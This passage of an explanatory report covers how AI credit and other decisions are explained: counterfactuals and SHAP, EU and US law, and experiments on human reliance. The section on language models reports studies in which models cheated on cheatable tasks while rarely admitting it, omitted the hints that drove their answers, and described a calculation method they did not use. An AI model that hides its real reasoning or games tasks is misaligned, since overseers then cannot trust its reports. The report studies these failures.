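| Gradient (how fast the score changes at the applicant's exact details) | Smooth models in general | Smooth models whose gradients are limited and cannot change too fast |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees of limited depth |
| Anchor (a rule that usually gives the same result, such as "refuse if debts exceed $10,000") | Decision trees of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | Decision trees of limited depth, or of any depth if the rule has no exceptions |
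| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | Decision trees of any depth and continuous models in general | Decision trees of limited depth, and models whose score cannot change too fast |

A counterfactual is more informative if the lender can guarantee that it is the nearest case with a different result, because the applicant then knows that no smaller change would have been enough. The search programs lenders would use in practice usually do not guarantee this.

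If the lender tells her that she would have scored 40 with certain debts, that remains true despite these results, however complicated the model is. But unless she knows something about the model, she can't infer what would happen if her debts were slightly lower still, or if she were a year older when she reapplied.

An explanation can also be informative without being useful. To count as informative, it only has to rule out one pattern of predictions, and a decision tree 20 questions deep still counts as having limited depth, even though it can sort people into more than a million groups. The negative results are therefore more important than the positive ones. Günther and colleagues suggest adding information about how stable an explanation is, which the lender can work out but the applicant cannot.

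### Explanation Cards

A proposal from October 2026 would make the lender supply this information. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) imagine a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account. A bank refuses her a loan and tells her that she would need $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. She assumes that having more than $14,000 would not hurt her and that being two years older will not matter, but both assumptions could be false for a complicated model.

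An Explanation Card states which assumptions of this kind are safe. The researchers made one for a decision tree that they had trained on old German credit records. It contains the following information:

- The bank refused the loan because the applicant has no savings, and savings of 100 Deutschmarks would change the result.
- This remains true with higher savings, but only if she doesn't open a checking account.
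- Her housing and any other loans make no difference.
- A change in her job or in the number of people who depend on her could lead to another refusal.
- Similar applicants under 26 and a half would receive the same advice.

The researchers proved that a counterfactual is informative, in the sense of their earlier paper, if it comes with a region of stability within which the advice continues to hold. The card gives the size of the region, so an applicant can see if it is too small to help her. She may also find something to object to, since it seems strange that opening a checking account could lead to her being refused a loan. A letter that mentioned only her savings would not have revealed this.

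They also designed a card for doctors who use SHAP. In one of their examples, a plot of SHAP values suggests that a patient's predicted risk of heart disease would rise with age, but the prediction falls when a program increases only the age. This can happen because the SHAP values of the other details change at the same time. The card shows how much the prediction really changes for the patient and 50 similar people, so the doctor can tell when the plot is misleading.

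Nobody has yet tested whether people understand these cards. The cards leave the lender free to choose which counterfactual to offer, so they don't remove the conflict of interest that Bordt and colleagues describe. But they commit the lender to definite claims about how its model treats a range of cases, which an auditor could check. The lender would also have to keep the same model until the applicant reapplied, or promise to honour the card if the model changed.

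### When a language model gives its own reasons

A lender could instead ask a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to assess the application and write its reasons. The explanation may read like a loan officer's letter, but the model produces it like any other text, by predicting what comes next. Nothing in that process ensures that the explanation describes how the model reached its decision.

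Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful by changing something in the input. If the model's answer changes too, a faithful explanation should mention the altered feature. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) summarises some early results. Turpin and colleagues found that models often gave answers that followed a social stereotype and justified them without mentioning the feature that had triggered it. Lanham and colleagues found that models' answers depended on the reasoning written out beforehand more in some tasks than in others, and often less in larger models.

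In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer mention what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, they added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the suggested answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. In another experiment, they trained models on tasks that could be won by cheating. The models learned to cheat in more than 99% of cases, but for most of the tasks they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

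These rates describe models from early 2025, and newer models may do better or worse. They also come from hints that a model could follow without much reasoning, so they may not apply to problems it has to work through step by step. The test can show that an explanation is unfaithful, but not that it is faithful. If the lender changes the applicant's name and the decision stays the same, it learns only that the name made no difference in this case. Her postcode might still have affected the decision without appearing in the stated reasons.

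Veldanda's own study, from May 2026, tested whether models explain decisions equally well to everyone. It used 80 scenarios from hiring, medicine, credit and law, each in two versions that differed only in a detail, such as a name, that suggested the person's race, sex, age or religion. Five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, explained both versions, producing 400 pairs of explanations. The two explanations in a pair differed by 30 words on average, with averages of 74 for Qwen3 32B and about 13 for Llama 3.3 70B. Paired explanations also differed in tone, reading difficulty and how tentative they were.

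Veldanda reports that all these differences are statistically significant, but the analysis tested only whether their size, regardless of direction, was greater than zero. Any two explanations are likely to differ a little, even if both are for white men. The study included no pairs from the same group for comparison, so this result doesn't show whether explanations differ more between groups than within them. The results that take direction into account are more useful, but they are mixed. Models gave fewer distinct reasons to Muslim applicants than to Christian ones in 62% of pairs, but there were only 40 such pairs. Women received longer explanations than men, while length did not differ significantly between white people and racial minorities.

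Veldanda also tried telling the two models with the largest differences to ignore personal characteristics, or to give everyone equally detailed explanations. Neither instruction significantly reduced the differences in length or tone. So a lender that uses a language model to write its letters should not assume that telling it to be fair is enough. The lender could test the model with pairs of names from different groups and pairs from the same group, and compare the results.

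The study's design also shows how little such explanations can prove. Each prompt stated a decision and asked the model to justify it, so the models were explaining decisions they had not made. When Veldanda also asked them to justify the opposite decision about the same person, they nearly always supplied an explanation. A lender could likewise decide to refuse an applicant and have a language model write plausible reasons afterwards.

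### Looking inside the model

Some researchers study a model's computation directly so that they don't have to rely on its own account. They look for patterns of activity that correspond to concepts or steps in a calculation, then alter these patterns to see whether the output changes as expected. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a paper by Anthropic researchers, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the approximate size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in school, which involves carrying the 1. The tracing gave the researchers evidence that this description was untrue, which they could not have got from the explanation alone. But the paper reports that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried,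 and that even then it captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

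## What the law requires to be explained

Lenders and credit agencies often explain a decision only because a law obliges them to, so what they tell people depends largely on what the law counts as an explanation. In the European Union, the most important such law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 to organisations that use personal data. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether it gave anyone a right to an explanation. In 2025 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that it does, in a case about a mobile phone contract.

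### The dispute over the GDPR

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, people have a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their own view, contest the decision, and demand that a human intervene. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

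Neither article mentions an explanation of a particular decision. That appears only in Recital 71, which lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards people should have. Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law. Judges use them to interpret the articles, but recitals do not create rights by themselves.

In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that it did not. They pointed out that the legislators had considered putting the right in the binding text but left it in the recital. They read Article 15(1)(h) as covering only how a system works in general, which a lender could describe before anyone applied for a loan. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered the same year that information is "meaningful", as the article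 requires, only if the person can use it, for example to contest a decision.

On the first view, the lender could tell the refused loan applicant in its letter that it scores people on their income, debts and payment history. On the second, it would have to tell her something about why she scored 20.

### When a score counts as a decision

A person could claim an explanation under Article 22 only if there had been an automated decision, and credit agencies could argue that they didn't make any. In the SCHUFA case, which the Court of Justice decided in December 2023, a lender in Germany had refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. When she asked about the score, SCHUFA told her what it was and outlined its method, but treated the weights it gave to different facts as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision.

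The Court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, the agency would owe the woman no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give her one because it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

The invented case clearly meets this condition, because the applicant's lender automatically refuses everyone who scores below 40. It would be less clear if a loan officer made the final decision. An officer who rejects everyone with a low score is drawing strongly on it, but one who often overrules the score may not be. The Court did not say how much an officer must rely on the score to count as drawing strongly on it.

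Buijsman recommends that the model approve the easy cases and an officer decide the rest without seeing the scores. If the officer then refused an applicant, that would probably not count as an automated decision under the ruling. The applicant could ask the officer for his reasons but, oddly, she might have no right under the GDPR to learn why the model had not approved her.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

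The Court of Justice of the EU settled most of the dispute about explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused to give or extend a €10-a-month contract to a customer identified as CK. The company relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, according to which she could not afford it.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, claiming that a trade secret protected anything it had not already told her, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK that it gave "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data about her, but the judges found that this did not enable her to understand how it had arrived at her score.

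The ruling was final, but CK still got no explanation. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the agency had done enough, although it had told her nothing new. She sued again. This time the court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the agency would have to disclose, and the expert listed:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
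- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted the agency to supply a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check whether the rest was true. She had good reason to check, because according to the information the agency had sent her, her credit was very good. That information did not seem to describe the assessment that had lost her the contract.

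The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR requires. The Court answered on 27 February 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. Its main argument was about what the information is for:

1. A person has the right to give her view on an automated decision and to contest it.
2. She cannot do this effectively unless she first understands the reasons for the decision.
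3. So the information she receives must enable her to understand those reasons.

This is close to what Selbst and Powles had argued. It also resembles Vredenburgh's moral argument from informed self-advocacy, though the judges were interpreting a statute and did not need to claim that everyone has such a right. They used Recital 71 as support but found the right in the article itself, so it no longer matters much that the recital is not binding.

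### What the explanation must contain

The Court held that an organisation must explain, concisely and in plain language, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The person should be able to tell which of her data the organisation used. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), she should also understand how it used them.

The lender in the invented case would still break the law if it sent the applicant the formula, every parameter of its model or a detailed description of every step in the calculation, because most people could not understand them. The Court also stated that complexity does not relieve an organisation of the duty to explain, so the lender could not excuse itself by saying that its model is too complicated.

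The Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept a counterfactual explanation, one that tells CK to what extent a change in the data would have led to a different result. A lender could easily produce one. But the Court did not say which of several true counterfactuals an organisation must choose, so a lender that expects a complaint could pick the one hardest to dispute.

The requirement to explain what the organisation "actually applied" is stricter. Dun & Bradstreet had described a calculation with equal weights, and the Court held that if its real assessment of CK differed from the result of that calculation, it must explain how it had reached the assessment. The same reasoning counts against many post-hoc explanations. If a lender trains a simple model to imitate its opaque one and describes the simple model to an applicant, it is explaining a procedure it didn't use. A counterfactual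 avoids this problem because it shows what the real model does when the applicant's details are changed.

The Court seems to assume that an organisation can always find an explanation that is true, short and easy to understand. Nobody has shown that such an explanation exists for every opaque model. If none exists for the lender's model, the judgment implies that the lender should not use it to refuse people without human involvement, since a lender with a simpler model could have complied. The judges did not draw this conclusion, and a national court might accept a counterfactual explanation without deciding the question.

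An applicant has a separate right under Article 15 to see her own data. So if the lender has recorded someone else's missed payment on her file, she can find the mistake without any explanation of the model.

### How judges weigh trade secrets

Austrian law had a general rule that people could not see their data if this would endanger a company's trade secrets. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule. Trade secrets deserve some protection, but somebody has to weigh them against the person's rights in each case, and the person should still receive some information.

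If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if the explanation would reveal information about other people. A judge in Vienna could therefore compare CK's score with other customers' scores, as the expert wanted, without showing her theirs.

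This addresses secrecy, the simplest of the three kinds of opacity that Burrell distinguished, but does much less about the other two. A judge who receives the lender's model can read its parameters no better than the applicant can, and would need an expert to run the model on altered applications. The Court said that a judge may demand the material needed to check an explanation, but did not discuss how she should check it.

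CK's case also suggests that a right may be worth little to someone who has to enforce it alone. The Court of Justice interprets EU law but does not decide the dispute, so the case went back to Vienna. By then more than five years had passed since CK first won, and few people would go to so much trouble over a contract that would have cost €120 a year. Companies may still change their letters because of the judgment, since courts throughout the EU must follow it.

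### Three duties in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, adds duties that apply whether or not a decision is fully automated. It bans some uses of AI and allows others, which it calls "high-risk", only under detailed requirements. Annex III of the Act lists uses that count as high-risk, including assessing whether a person is creditworthy. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or puts its name on it, from the deployer, which uses it. A lender that buys a scoring model is a deployer, while one that builds a model for its own use is both provider and deployer.

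| Duty | Who owes it | Whom it is meant to help | What it would involve for a credit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13, transparency | Provider | Deployer | Instructions that allow the lender to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" |
| Article 14, human oversight | Provider, through the design of the system | The lender's staff and, through them, applicants | A way for a loan officer to understand the model's limits, disregard or reverse a score, and stop the system |
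| Article 86, explanation | Deployer | Affected person | "Clear and meaningful explanations" of the model's role and of the main elements of the decision |

Article 13 requires the provider to tell the lender what the system is for, how accurate it is and what risks it has. The provider must also describe the system's ability to supply information that helps explain an output, but only "where applicable". The article does not require a model that people can understand. A provider could sell the lender a model that cannot supply this information and say so in the instructions. The lender might then owe the applicant an explanation that the provider had given it no means of producing.

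Article 14 concerns the people who work with the system. A loan officer, for example, should be able to interpret a score correctly and remain aware that people tend to rely too much on machines. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Experiments are needed to show whether these people notice a system's mistakes, and a lender could comply fully with Article 14 even if its loan officer never overruled a score.

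Article 86 is the only one of the three that lets the applicant herself make a demand. The European Commission's *Article 86* page summarises it as a right to explanations of decisions that significantly affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers any decision that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a listed high-risk system, so the lender could not avoid it by having an officer sign the refusal. The applicant does not have to prove that the refusal harmed her rights, only to consider that it did.

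It is less certain what she would receive. The model's role is easy to explain, since the lender refuses anyone who scores below 40 and she scored 20. The "main elements of the decision" could mean only the score and the cut-off, or could also include the debts that lowered her score. The second interpretation is more plausible, because the explanation has to be meaningful and she would learn almost nothing from the score alone. But the article concerns the decision, not the model's internal workings. An officer who had reached her own view could satisfy it by giving her reasons and saying how far she had relied on the score. This wording fits Robbins's view that people need explanations of decisions, not of machines.

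Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the GDPR gives that right for fully automated decisions. The revised consumer credit directive of 2023, which EU countries had to apply from 20 November 2026, adds protection for loans. If a lender uses automated processing to assess whether a consumer can repay, she can ask for an explanation of the assessment, give her own view and request a review, even if a person made the final decision. So Article 86 may matter more to a job applicant rejected with the help of a ranking program than to someone refused a loan.

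### When Article 86 starts to apply

The AI Act was due to apply in general from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed part of it shortly before that date. Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 13, 14 and 26, will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems that are part of regulated products. The amendment did not change the wording of these three articles, as the list of amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms.

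The legislators did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86, so on one reading people have had a right to these explanations since 2 August 2026. This reading is supported by the legislators' reason for the delay, which was to give companies more time because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A lender doesn't need a technical standard to explain why it refused someone a loan.

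On the other reading, the right exists but does not yet cover any decisions. It concerns decisions based on a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III". Article 6(2), which classifies the listed systems as high-risk, is in Section 1 of Chapter III and so does not apply until December 2027. One could argue that until then no system is legally high-risk, so a lender cannot have based a decision on one. Someone who favours the first reading could reply that the list is already part of the Act, so it is clear which systems Article 86 refers to.

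Another provision makes the second reading more likely to prevail in practice. Under the amended Article 111(2), if a high-risk system was in use before Chapter III takes effect, the Act applies to its "operators", who include deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. The lender's model is already in use, so on a literal reading the lender would owe the applicant nothing under Article 86 today, whichever date is right. It might owe her nothing in 2029 either if it had not significantly changed the design. Public authorities, however, must bring such systems into line by 2 August 2030.

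The legislators may not have intended this. In Recital 39, they explain the exemption as a way to let companies keep selling a model already on the market without having to meet new requirements or get new certificates. Refusing to give an affected person an explanation is a different matter, and a court could decide that the exemption was not meant to cover it.

The available guidance does not settle when Article 86 takes effect. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* page gave the date as 2 August 2026, but that was before the amendment. In May 2026, the European Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, with more than 130 pages of examples. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), the examples indicate that the Commission wants to apply the category broadly, which would give Article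 86 a wide scope once it takes effect.

### A proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission also proposed changes to the GDPR, including to Article 22. The article gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions, with exceptions. The new text would instead have listed the circumstances in which organisations may make such decisions. It would also have made clear that a lender can treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The safeguards would have remained, but lenders would have found it easier to justify automating refusals.

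The governments of the member states seem to have resisted the changes to Article 22. In March, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found that the changes appeared to be gone from the Council's first compromise text. A progress note from the Council of the EU in June, *Proposal for a Regulation* (2026), also did not list Article 22 among the open issues. The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026).

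The law has not changed yet, so the present Article 22 still applies, together with the Court's interpretation of Article 15. As White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, negotiations can begin only when the European Parliament has agreed on its own position. Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), expects this in February 2027. The Commission's version could return in those negotiations.

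### Reasons for a credit refusal in the United States

American credit law has a simpler test for when an explanation is owed than any of these European rules. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, a refused applicant is entitled to the specific reasons, whether a model, a loan officer or both made the decision. This right doesn't depend on whether the decision was solely automated or the software was high-risk.

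The reasons can be short. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons, and the official commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The commentary's example is that the lender may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". In the scoring system that Winnie Taylor described, someone who had moved two years ago got fewer points than someone who had moved last month. An applicant who had moved two years ago and read "length of residence" in her letter would naturally think that she had not stayed long enough, when a more recent move would have earned her a better score.

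The commentary also allows different methods of choosing the reasons. A lender that uses a scoring system may compare the applicant with people who only just passed, factor by factor, and report where she fell furthest behind. It may instead compare her with the average of all applicants. As with SHAP, the choice of comparison can change which reasons are reported. American regulators accepted this flexibility long before there was software to explain opaque models.

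In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees consumer lending, stated in a circular that a lender cannot use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. This is firmer than anything the Court of Justice has said. A later administration can withdraw a circular, but the duty to give reasons is in the statute, which contains no exception for complicated models.

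An American applicant gets reasons without going to court, though they may be only four phrases from a list. A European applicant can demand an account of the procedure but may have to go to court to get it, as CK did. The American notice was also designed for scoring systems in which each factor has its own points. With an opaque model in which income matters only in combination with debts, a list of separate factors may be accurate and still omit the combination that mattered most.

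### Colorado and South Korea

Colorado passed a more demanding law in 2024. As signed, it would require a company that used AI to help make an unfavourable decision about someone's loan, job, housing or health care to state its principal reasons. The company would also have to describe how, and how much, the system had contributed, what kinds of data it had used and where they came from. The person could correct wrong data and appeal, with a human review if technically feasible. The law thus combined the statement of reasons required by American credit law with the European interest in the machine's role.

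Colorado's legislators began to rework the law before any of it applied. In August 2025, after companies complained about the cost of complying, they moved its start from February to the end of June 2026. The 2024 text is therefore better evidence of what legislators wanted than of what a lender in Colorado must now do for an applicant.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, a general AI law, has been in force since 22 January 2026. It places special duties on companies that offer "high-impact" AI, a category that includes loan screening. They must have a plan for explaining the system's results, the main criteria it used and, in outline, its training data. They must also provide for human supervision. The government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

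The Korean duty to explain applies only as far as is technically possible. A Korean lender could therefore argue that its model is too complex to explain, an excuse the Court of Justice rejected. But Korean borrowers also have rights under a credit information law amended in 2020. A person can ask whether a lender or agency assessed her automatically and, if so, what the result and main criteria were. She can also submit information in her favour and ask for a new calculation. For a refused applicant, a new calculation could be worth more than a better explanation because it gives her a second decision.

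### Asking for a justification instead

All these laws would permit a truthful letter telling the applicant that her postcode had lowered her score from 45 to 20. The letter would explain the lender's decision, but she would still have no loan. The GDPR lets her contest the refusal but does not specify what would make her objection succeed.

*Justifiability and AI* (2026) proposes asking for justifications directly, which suggests another way of dealing with opaque models. Where the lender cannot reliably show what caused its decision, a court could require it to show that the decision was right, or at least permissible. At present the applicant bears the risk that nobody can say exactly why she scored 20. Requiring the lender to justify the refusal would shift that risk to the lender, which seems fair, because it chose the model and profits from it.

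For decades, European judges have dealt with opaque pay systems in discrimination cases by shifting the burden of proof to the employer. In the Danfoss case of 1989, a Danish employer paid its staff supplements under a system that nobody outside management could understand, and women earned on average almost 7% less than men. The Court of Justice held that the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate, because it was so opaque that the women could not show which criteria had caused the difference.

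The 2015 case CHEZ is even closer to the letter about postcodes. A Bulgarian electricity company had put its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a district where most residents were Roma, while meters elsewhere were at eye level. The company said that people in the district tampered with them. The Court accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim, but the practice would be lawful only if there was no less harmful way to prevent it and the harm to residents was not excessive.

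If a court treated the applicant's refusal in the same way, the argument might run as follows:

1. The applicant shows that the lender refuses people from her ethnic group much more often than others, or that it uses postcodes and that hers is mainly a minority district.
2. The lender must then show that using postcodes serves a legitimate aim, such as avoiding defaults.
3. It must also show that it could not achieve this aim as well by less harmful means.

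The lender could do much of this without explaining the model. It could train a second model without postcodes and compare how well the two predict default. If the difference were very small, the lender would struggle to defend using postcodes, even though nobody understood either model. Since other details can stand in for the postcode, the court would also want to know how often the second model refused applicants from each group.

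This approach is limited because discrimination law protects people only on certain grounds. The applicant who lost points for closing two credit cards could not use it. She thinks the lender has drawn a foolish conclusion from a sensible act, but no general law prohibits foolish lending decisions. To hear her complaint, a court would need some other standard for what counts as a good reason to refuse a loan, and judges may be reluctant to invent one.

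A court still needs some explanation. The judge has to know that the postcode affected the decision before she can ask the lender to justify using it, though an expert's test of the model may be enough to show this without a full account of how the model works.

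## How people use explanations when they judge AI outputs

Many rules on AI rely on a person to catch a system's mistakes. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a loan officer is supposed to understand an AI system's credit score well enough to overrule it. Researchers have run dozens of experiments on whether people can do this and whether explanations help, and on average the explanations have helped very little.

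### Measuring appropriate reliance

A person relies on a system appropriately if she follows it when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. She can therefore err by following a wrong output or by overruling a correct one.

| | She follows the advice | She overrules the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

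It isn't enough to count how often people end up agreeing with good advice. If a radiologist and a program both report a tumour, the program may have persuaded her, or she may have seen the tumour for herself. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to answer once before they see the advice and again afterwards. They look only at cases where the first answer and the advice differ, and calculate two rates:

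- how often people whose first answer was wrong switch to right advice
- how often people whose first answer was right keep it against wrong advice

In the earlier example, the radiologist and the program disagree about 22 of 100 scans. The program is right on 16 of these and she is right on 6. If she switches to the program's answer on 12 of the 16 (75%) and keeps her own on 3 of the 6 (50%), she decides 15 of the 22 correctly. Adding the 74 scans that both got right, she finishes with 89 right answers, one fewer than the program alone.

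Schemmer and colleagues count a person's reliance on an AI system as appropriate overall only if the two together do better than either would alone. Other researchers use other standards. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, finds little research on which of them are valid across fields.

On some tasks, a program's mistakes follow no pattern that a person could notice, so she can't judge when to reject its advice. If the program is more accurate than she is overall, she should always follow it. An explanation can help her do better than that only if it tends to look different when the program is wrong.

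### What people do with advice

Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The program advising them was right about 86% of reviews in general, but the researchers chose the 16 so that half of its advice was wrong. Anyone who followed all the advice would have scored 50%, so Buijsman is wrong to cite the experiment as a case of people ignoring a highly accurate aid.

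One group saw the advice without explanations, and its accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.9% after the advice. These participants kept their first answer 72% of the time when they had been right and the advice was wrong, and 70% of the time when they had been wrong and the advice was right. Schemmer and colleagues take the 72% as a sign that people could recognise bad advice, but participants mostly stuck to their first answer whether the advice was right or wrong.

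The other group also saw which words in the review had counted most, as estimated by LIME. These participants switched to correct advice 39% of the time instead of 30%, an increase that was only just significant. When the advice was wrong, they kept their correct answers 69% of the time, which was not significantly different from 72%. Their accuracy rose from 53.9% to 56.3%, so the explanations seem to have helped a little.

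The opposite worry is over-reliance, and people often cite a 2022 field experiment as evidence of it. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each, purely on the applicants' mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so each had a right answer. Recruiters received one of three aids or none, and they knew how accurate their aid was. They practised on the first 12 applications, with feedback, and the results come from the other 32. The figures below are approximate and adjusted for differences between recruiters.

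| Aid | Advice followed | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 seconds |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Almost always right | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters did worse with the better of the two imperfect aids. Their accuracy was 75% with the weaker aid and 74% with the better one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The weaker aid had a clearer lead on a measure that also accounted for recruiters' confidence, but even that lead was only borderline significant. The experiment also does not show that a good aid is worse than none, although Ethan Mollick says it does in a passage from *Co-Intelligence* quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024).

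It is much clearer that the recruiters made poor use of the better aid. They could have been right about 85% of the time by always following its advice. Dell'Acqua argues that a good aid makes people stop paying attention, but these recruiters spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no aid. They also rejected the advice 26% of the time, although it was wrong only 15% of the time, so they must have overruled correct advice in at least 11% of cases. The weaker aid seems to have made people work harder, rather than the better one making them less attentive.

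Telling people how accurate a system is may not change their behaviour much. In a 2019 experiment that Buijsman reports, Yin and colleagues told some participants that a model was 95% accurate and others that it was 60% accurate. The first group agreed with the model 81% of the time and the second 75%.

### Adding and removing explanations

Dell'Acqua's recruiters received no explanations. People might catch more mistakes if they could see how a model works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some participants saw the model's formula, including the weight it gave to features such as floor area. Others saw only its prediction. The predictions were the same for everyone, so any difference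 in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

People who saw a formula with only two features were better at guessing what the model would predict, but they did not follow the model more closely when that would have helped them. In the first experiment, people who saw a formula were also less likely to correct the model when it greatly overpriced two apartments that had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The formula seems to have given them too much to look at. In a later experiment, when participants saw a note that these apartments were unusual, the difference almost disappeared.

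This is a problem for Rudin's proposal that institutions should use models people can read, because these models were about as easy to read as a scoring sheet. An auditor who spent a few hours on such a model could still find a bad rule in it, but a lender can't assume that a loan officer will notice the model's mistakes just because she can see its formula.

Several earlier experiments had found that explanations improved decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these experiments was more accurate than people were, with or without its help. In one, people judged 51% of hotel reviews correctly on their own, the program 87%, and people using the program 75%. In a case like this, anything that persuades people to follow the program will raise their accuracy, so an explanation can help even if it teaches them nothing.

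Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Everyone with AI help saw its answer and how confident it was, and some also saw an explanation. People and AI together did better than either alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their performance. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. In one beer review, for example, a reader who saw only the favourable opening highlighted could easily miss the negative ending.

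Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies. People who received AI advice with explanations did about half a standard deviation better than people with no help. Nearly all of this gain came from the advice. People who received both advice and explanations did 0.09 standard deviations better than people who received the advice alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with explanations would beat about 54% of those who had only the advice.

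Even this may overstate the benefit. It was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias, but 0.05 in those with the lowest, which was not significantly different from zero. Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation, although lists of important features had a small positive effect and counterfactual explanations had none. The studies measured whether explanations made the person deciding more accurate, so this result does not count against giving a counterfactual to a refused loan applicant, who wants to know how to get approved.

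### Explanations that persuade

More recent experiments may explain why the average effect is so small. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered difficult questions in three stages. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation. The explanation did not improve their accuracy, although their confidence had risen.

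Language models can write explanations that read like a colleague's advice, but this can make overreliance worse. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared predictions alone with predictions accompanied by different kinds of written explanation. Explanations made people rely on the AI more, but much of the increase was on wrong predictions, so accuracy hardly changed. The split between right and wrong predictions came from an exploratory analysis, but it matches what Bansal and colleagues found with simpler explanations.

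*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) warns against concluding from its results that written explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. The explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But people overruled wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, which was not a significant difference.

In all these experiments, explanations seem to have worked mainly by persuading people to follow the AI. That improves decisions when the AI is usually right and people are too reluctant to follow it, as in the earlier study, where the program judged about 87% of hotel reviews correctly and people using it judged about 75% correctly. It doesn't help an officer whose job is to find the cases where the AI is wrong.

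### When an explanation makes checking easier

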